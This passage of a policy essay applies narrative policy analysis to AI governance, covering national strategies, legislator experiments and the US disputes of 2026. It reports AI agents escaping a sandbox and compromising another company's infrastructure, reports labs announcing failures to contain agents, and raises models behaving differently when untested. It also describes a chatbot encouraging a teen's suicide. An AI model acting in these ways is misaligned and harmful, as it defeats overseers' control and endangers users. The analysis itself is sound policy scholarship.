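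Their study compares one text from each of three camps. The other two are the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which celebrates rapid development, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (2022), which focuses on AI's effects on marginalized communities. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless people take the radical action the writers recommend. But they deliberately chose manifesto-style texts, which tend to offer stark choices. They acknowledge that they did not trace how these ideas reach policymakers.

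One of their own examples, the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that the story can allow for more policy options. The institute studies catastrophic risks, including loss of control, as well as misuse, bias and the resilience of society. Its staff can take the possibility of catastrophe seriously without treating a global halt as the only policy worth considering.

### How common the stories are

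Several studies have analysed the stories in government documents. In *Strategically Constructed Narratives on Artificial Intelligence*, Guenduez and Mettler studied the national AI policies of 33 countries through close reading and structural topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how the frequency of each group varies, for example by country or year. They found six common narratives, whose prominence varied over time and between countries, and that governments tended to play down the risks of AI or play up its opportunities.

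The count of six is compatible with the three stories here, because it depends on how finely researchers divide the material. A country's classification also depends on which document they choose. Spill's *How Countries Write Their AI Futures* classifies the United States as growth-oriented based on its 2025 Action Plan, but notes that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it in a different group.

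Bucher and colleagues studied how AI strategies persuade by analyzing 22 documents from 21 European countries, 1,068 pages in all, published between September 2017 and February 2020. They also interviewed three policy experts, and one of the researchers observed three drafting committees over six months. They found that governments attached values such as fairness to AI, connected it with national culture and everyday life, and paired fears with hopes to create urgency. The Czech strategy mentions that a Czech writer coined the word "robot". The Belgian strategy promises that AI will free people's time for family and creativity, then warns that the country risks falling behind.

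Software that scored the emotional tone of each sentence rated most of the text neutral or positive and, in most of the documents, a smaller share negative. Such software relies on lists of words, so it may count a dry passage about risk management as negative. The researchers say they did not measure what readers felt or did.

In one of their interviews, a policy adviser said that the drafters had set very general goals and wanted to create "something like a political mandate for action", which is close to Roe's account of what policy stories are for. Another adviser recalled a country whose president had imposed rhetoric about the fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution.

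The fears that Bucher and colleagues quote from the strategies are about unemployment, biased hiring, loss of privacy and falling behind. These belong to the disruption and competition stories, which suggests that the catastrophe story had little place in European national strategies before 2020. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, found that US policymakers paid considerable attention to ethics but partly absorbed ethical concerns into those about economic innovation and geopolitical competition.

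Who tells the stories also matters. Leach studied six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Most of the participants represented the technology industry. Leach finds that participants used narratives about AI's effects to argue for particular kinds of regulation and to portray other kinds as anything from infeasible to anti-American. We can't tell from these hearings what Congress would have done if it had heard from different witnesses.

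### Whether stories influence legislators

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested this in an experiment reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails, which contained a story, expert information or, as a control, only a description of the think tank. Each type had two versions, one emphasizing economic and geopolitical competition and the other emphasizing ethics. The competition story was about the growing competition between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

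The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on a link or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34% (30% in a later summary by Schiff and Schiff). These are relative increases, so if 10% of the control group had responded, the rates would have been 12.8% for expert information and 13.4% for stories. The study therefore shows that stories can attract about as much attention as expert information, even on a technical subject, but not that they work better. The competition and ethics versions did equally well, and offices in states with less experience of AI legislation responded more.

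The experiment measured clicks, which are weak evidence of how legislators would vote, and it took place a year before ChatGPT was released. It did not test the catastrophe story. It also compared stories with facts, whereas Roe claims that a complete alternative is more persuasive than a critique. To test that claim, researchers would need to send some legislators a critique of an AI policy and others the same critique with a worked-out replacement.

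## Comparing the AI stories to find a problem that can be worked on

Roe's remaining steps are to sort the critics of the dominant stories, compare the opposed accounts, and ask whether the result gives conventional analysts something to work on. Searches found no published study that takes AI policy through all four steps, so the sorting and the two metanarratives below are a new application of the method.

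The nearest published comparison is by Oldenburg and Papyshev, who compare their three camps on four points: the future each camp wants, what it thinks is wrong with society now, how it views science and technology, and how much control it thinks people have over AI's risks. They use the comparison to criticize the camps for treating the future as fixed, whereas Roe would use it to look for a metanarrative.

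### Whether AI policy is polarized

Roe's method is needed only when the sides in a dispute share too little ground to settle it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff looked for party divisions over AI in US state legislatures. They emailed a survey to 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it, a response rate of about 2%.

Democrats and Republicans agreed on general questions. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than something that would not be too difficult to address. They disagreed more about remedies and particular uses. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, and 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

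The researchers also followed four legislative debates in three states. A 2019 Idaho bill on software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias to correct. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement but kept public access to the software's workings, and the bill passed unanimously. Illinois legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must tell applicants when AI reviews their video interviews, but some Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. Colorado legislators split on party lines over a 2021 bill on insurance pricing, but some Republicans who had opposed it voted the next year for a bill restricting facial recognition.

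Party-line voting is different from polarization in Roe's sense, because legislators can vote against each other and still agree on a lot. Idaho's legislators found agreement by changing the problem from bias to secrecy, which is close to what Roe asks an analyst to do. But the agreement may have been shallow. Jacobson and colleagues suspect a "pseudo-consensus" on light rules of this kind, in which Republicans may have accepted the rules as an endorsement of AI and Democrats as a first step towards stricter regulation.

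None of the four debates was about superintelligence, on which the parties share much less. Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* describes one group that expects AI to soon do all human cognitive work and another that thinks this is impossible or refuses to take it seriously. Evidence about current products won't settle whether to ban superintelligence, because the two groups disagree about what later products will be able to do. AI policy therefore seems polarized, in Roe's sense, over advanced AI, but much less so over hiring software.

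### Sorting the critics

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is a counterstory. In it, researchers invent new AI methods quickly, but companies take much longer to build reliable products from them, and organizations take longer still to change how they work. AI transforms the economy over decades while people stay in control. The essay's main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

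The essay also gives a reason to expect delays where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

An official could act on this story because it supports policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, meaning better able to absorb harm and recover. It also gives officials a reason to avoid drastic controls, which, according to the essay, would probably make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

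Some of the essay's evidence is old. It cites a finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and use has grown since. A harder problem is its premise that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. According to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely) in July 2026 and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face did not have to adopt the agents to be harmed by them. A defender of the essay could reply that this was a familiar kind of security failure and that resilience is the right remedy.

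Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* is closer to a nonstory. It criticizes companies for testing their systems on narrow tasks and then claiming broad abilities such as reasoning. It advises officials to ask what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. These are good questions, and the brief may well be right that the mismatch leads to bad policy. But an official who finds a mismatch still doesn't know whether to subsidize the company, retrain workers or delay a model.

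### The events of June and July 2026

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group on internet policy, argues that US policy has followed two incompatible stories for four years and that they collided that summer. The catastrophe story supports slowing down with other countries, while the competition story supports speeding up alone.

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists the order's subjects as AI cybersecurity, a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, and the enforcement of cybercrime law. The order asks companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats this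 as a sharp change of direction. But according to the Internet Governance Project, the order's first section still praises the absence of burdensome regulation, and its third disclaims any mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied mandatory export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to keep foreign nationals from using them anywhere, including in the United States. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the ban on June 30.

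Two open letters followed. On July 24, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published one urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Over 100 companies signed it. In "Pacing the Frontier", published two days later, 1,324 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

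An Internet Governance Project essay calls the government's position incoherent, and Anthropic's too, because pacing would require cooperation with China while Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. This is partly right, since the two stories do conflict over pacing. A state that believes it is in a race will regard slowing down as losing. But the competition story alone can explain the export controls, because it gives a government a reason to keep its best models away from foreigners. A security review fits that story too, and the essay concedes that the race encourages both measures. The charge against Anthropic is also weaker than it looks, because the essay treats the company as a signatory of the pacing letter but describes the signers as employees, who may not share their employer's views.

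The essay then offers a story of its own, in which markets constrain AI as they constrain any other industry. In this story, American and Chinese firms depend on the same supply chains, customers choose from both, and AI governance is just like internet governance. The essay calls this story "neither polarized nor polarizing". People who fear losing control of AI are unlikely to agree, because the essay summarizes their fear as belief in "an autonomous, omnipotent life form". The market story is a second counterstory and can't serve as a metanarrative, because it holds only if the other two stories are wrong.

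### Two beliefs in one European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 accommodates more than one story, but that doesn't make it a metanarrative either. Boine traces its two layers to different groups. The officials who began work on it around 2020 were thinking of scandals over automated decisions. Amazon had built a hiring tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and the Dutch tax authority's software had wrongly flagged thousands of families as benefit cheats. The first draft therefore treated AI as a product that makes decisions about people, and set strict rules for uses such as hiring, credit and policing.

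ChatGPT's release in November 2022 upset this scheme because a system that could write both poetry and computer code had no single use to regulate. With negotiations already under way and little evidence of harm from such systems, legislators turned to researchers who worried about catastrophic risks. These researchers proposed treating the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of its danger. Under the final law, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Later guidelines suggest 10²³ operations as one indication that a model counts as general-purpose.

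The layers can miss companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. A chatbot trained with 10²² operations would be at a thousandth of the first threshold and a tenth of the second, and it wouldn't make decisions about hiring or credit. Yet Boine describes a 14-year-old who formed a romantic relationship with a Character.AI persona and killed himself after it encouraged him to do so.

Boine calls the two sets of beliefs incompatible in one place and "not necessarily incompatible" in another. The second description seems better, because a government can consistently worry about both biased software and very powerful models. But the law sets separate rules for each worry, whereas a metanarrative would address how they are related. Adding one party's list of dangers to another's leaves the analyst with two separate problems and no reason to look for a danger that is on neither list.

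Boine suggests a different story, in which regulation earns the public's trust so that the adoption of AI lasts. This is the start of a counterstory to the claim that rules hold back innovation. It is more about how companies should treat their customers than about what a government should do with a dangerous model.

### First candidate: facts that governments can't verify

One possible metanarrative is that every story depends on facts about AI's capabilities and use that governments can't yet verify.

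| Story | What officials would need to know | Who has most of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | How far behind the rival is, and how much of its progress comes from copying | AI companies and intelligence agencies |
| Disruption | How much work people have handed over to AI | Employers and AI companies |
| Catastrophe | What unreleased models can do, and whether their developers can contain them | AI companies |
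| Normal technology | How fast organizations are changing the way they work | Employers |

This explains how people can hold all four stories at once. Without facts that everyone accepts, each camp plans for the mistake it fears most, such as falling behind, losing control or restricting a harmless technology. The lack of agreed facts also explains some of the government's behaviour in 2026. According to the Internet Governance Project, executives from Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned Washington that Chinese firms were catching up by training their systems on the outputs of American models. Officials who can't check such a warning have to decide how far to trust companies that would benefit from restrictions on their competitors.

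The restated problem is how to get reliable evidence out of the companies, and conventional analysts have worked on similar problems in aviation, medicine and banking. They could help a government design mandatory incident reports, powers of investigation and rules on disclosing how companies use AI internally. LawAI notes that in the weeks before August 24, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents, so investigators would have had several incidents to examine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) opposes accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions. Reporting rules have some support in both US parties. *AI #179 Part 2*, by thezvi, describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill by a Democrat and a Republican that would require reports on models, internal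 use and incidents.

Statisticians could also advise on how much an inspection can prove. Suppose an inspector runs 300 independent tests and the model never tries to escape. At the usual 95% confidence level, the inspector can conclude that it would try in fewer than about 1% of such tests. That could still mean up to 10,000 attempts in a million tasks, so an official who wants a stronger assurance would need many more tests. Even then, the result would mean little if the model behaved differently when it was not being tested.

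This candidate has a weakness, because it resembles the call for more research that Roe warned critics of the commons story against. It avoids that objection only if officials can act now, for example by requiring incident reports this year, without waiting for the results. The Idaho bill is also a warning, because everyone there could vote for openness since it postponed the argument about bias. AI companies and their critics could agree on inspections for the same reason.

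Inspections also wouldn't settle whether to pause development. Supporters and opponents of a pause could accept the same inspection programme, but supporters would want governments to halt development while the inspectors work, and opponents would want it to continue until the inspectors find something.

### Second candidate: who may decide on a release

The other candidate is that the parties are arguing about who may decide to release an AI model, and by what procedure. In the summer of 2026, each had a different answer. The signers of Huang's letter wanted open-weight developers to remain free to decide. The executive order gave security officials an early look at new models but no formal veto, though the Commerce Department then exercised something very like one. The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted countries to be able to slow development together, and the Internet Governance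 Project preferred to leave much more to markets.

Believing two stories at once is less odd than the Internet Governance Project suggests, because someone can want American companies to lead and still want an outsider to check a model first. The hard question is whom to trust with the check and under what rules.

Administrative law, which governs how agencies make decisions, has standard answers to parts of that question. An agency can publish its criteria, hear the company, give reasons and allow an appeal. Critics said the June arrangement had no written standards and no appeal, and would rely on classified tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finalized the framework in August but not published it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework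 covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments, all of which lawyers could settle by drafting a rule.

The ban on Anthropic's models shows what a better procedure might change. It took effect immediately, so Americans lost access along with foreigners. With two weeks' notice and a list of acceptable identity checks, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving Americans. If officials feared an attack within days, two weeks would have been too long, but the law also allows an emergency order that lapses unless the agency justifies it at a hearing.

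This candidate fits the disruption story badly. People lose their jobs when employers adopt AI, which may happen long after a release and doesn't depend on any single model. A release procedure also does nothing about agents that escape from a sandbox before their developer releases them, unless it covers internal use. And it applies only within the country that adopts it. No American agency had the authority to stop the Chinese company Moonshot AI from releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16.

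A good procedure doesn't settle the question of a pause either. It can make a refusal lawful and open to challenge, but somebody still has to decide when to refuse. People who believe that a superintelligent system would kill everyone would reject any procedure that could approve one, much as an opponent of animal experiments rejects a committee that licenses such experiments.

The verification candidate covers more of the stories and would deal better with companion chatbots, since a rule on reporting harm to users doesn't have to depend on a model's size. The release candidate is closer to what Americans were fighting about in 2026. If a US agency could pursue only one, release procedure is probably the better place to start, because evidence gathered under a secret framework can't persuade people who aren't allowed to see it. The agency would soon need to work on verification too, since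 it could hardly give reasons for refusing a model it couldn't test.

### Cooperation in narrow technical domains

Both candidates rely on tools that work inside one country. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy*, published in the *MIT Science Policy Review* in August 2026, covers relations between the United States, China and the European Union. It attributes their diverging policies partly to stories about national identity and the proper role of government. It says policymakers would ideally learn to understand one another's stories. As a more practical alternative, it proposes looking for narrow technical areas where countries need the same thing.

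Countries might agree on a common format for reporting AI security incidents, or on how to measure whether a model can break into computer systems. Neither would require China and the United States to agree about who should lead in AI. Such agreements are not a metanarrative, since each government keeps its own account of the problem without restating it. They have the advantage of requiring less of rival governments than either candidate metanarrative does. The United States could keep restricting chip exports while its engineers compared test methods with Chinese engineers, which would lessen the contradiction that the Internet Governance Project found in the demand for pacing.

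The proposal overlaps with the verification candidate, because shared measurements would give both governments some of the facts they lack. But a technical domain may not stay narrow. A good test of whether a model can attack computer networks also helps its developer build a better attacker, so security agencies may refuse to share it. Measurements that would help countries slow down together would also show them who was ahead, and a government that believed it was winning might see less reason to slow down.
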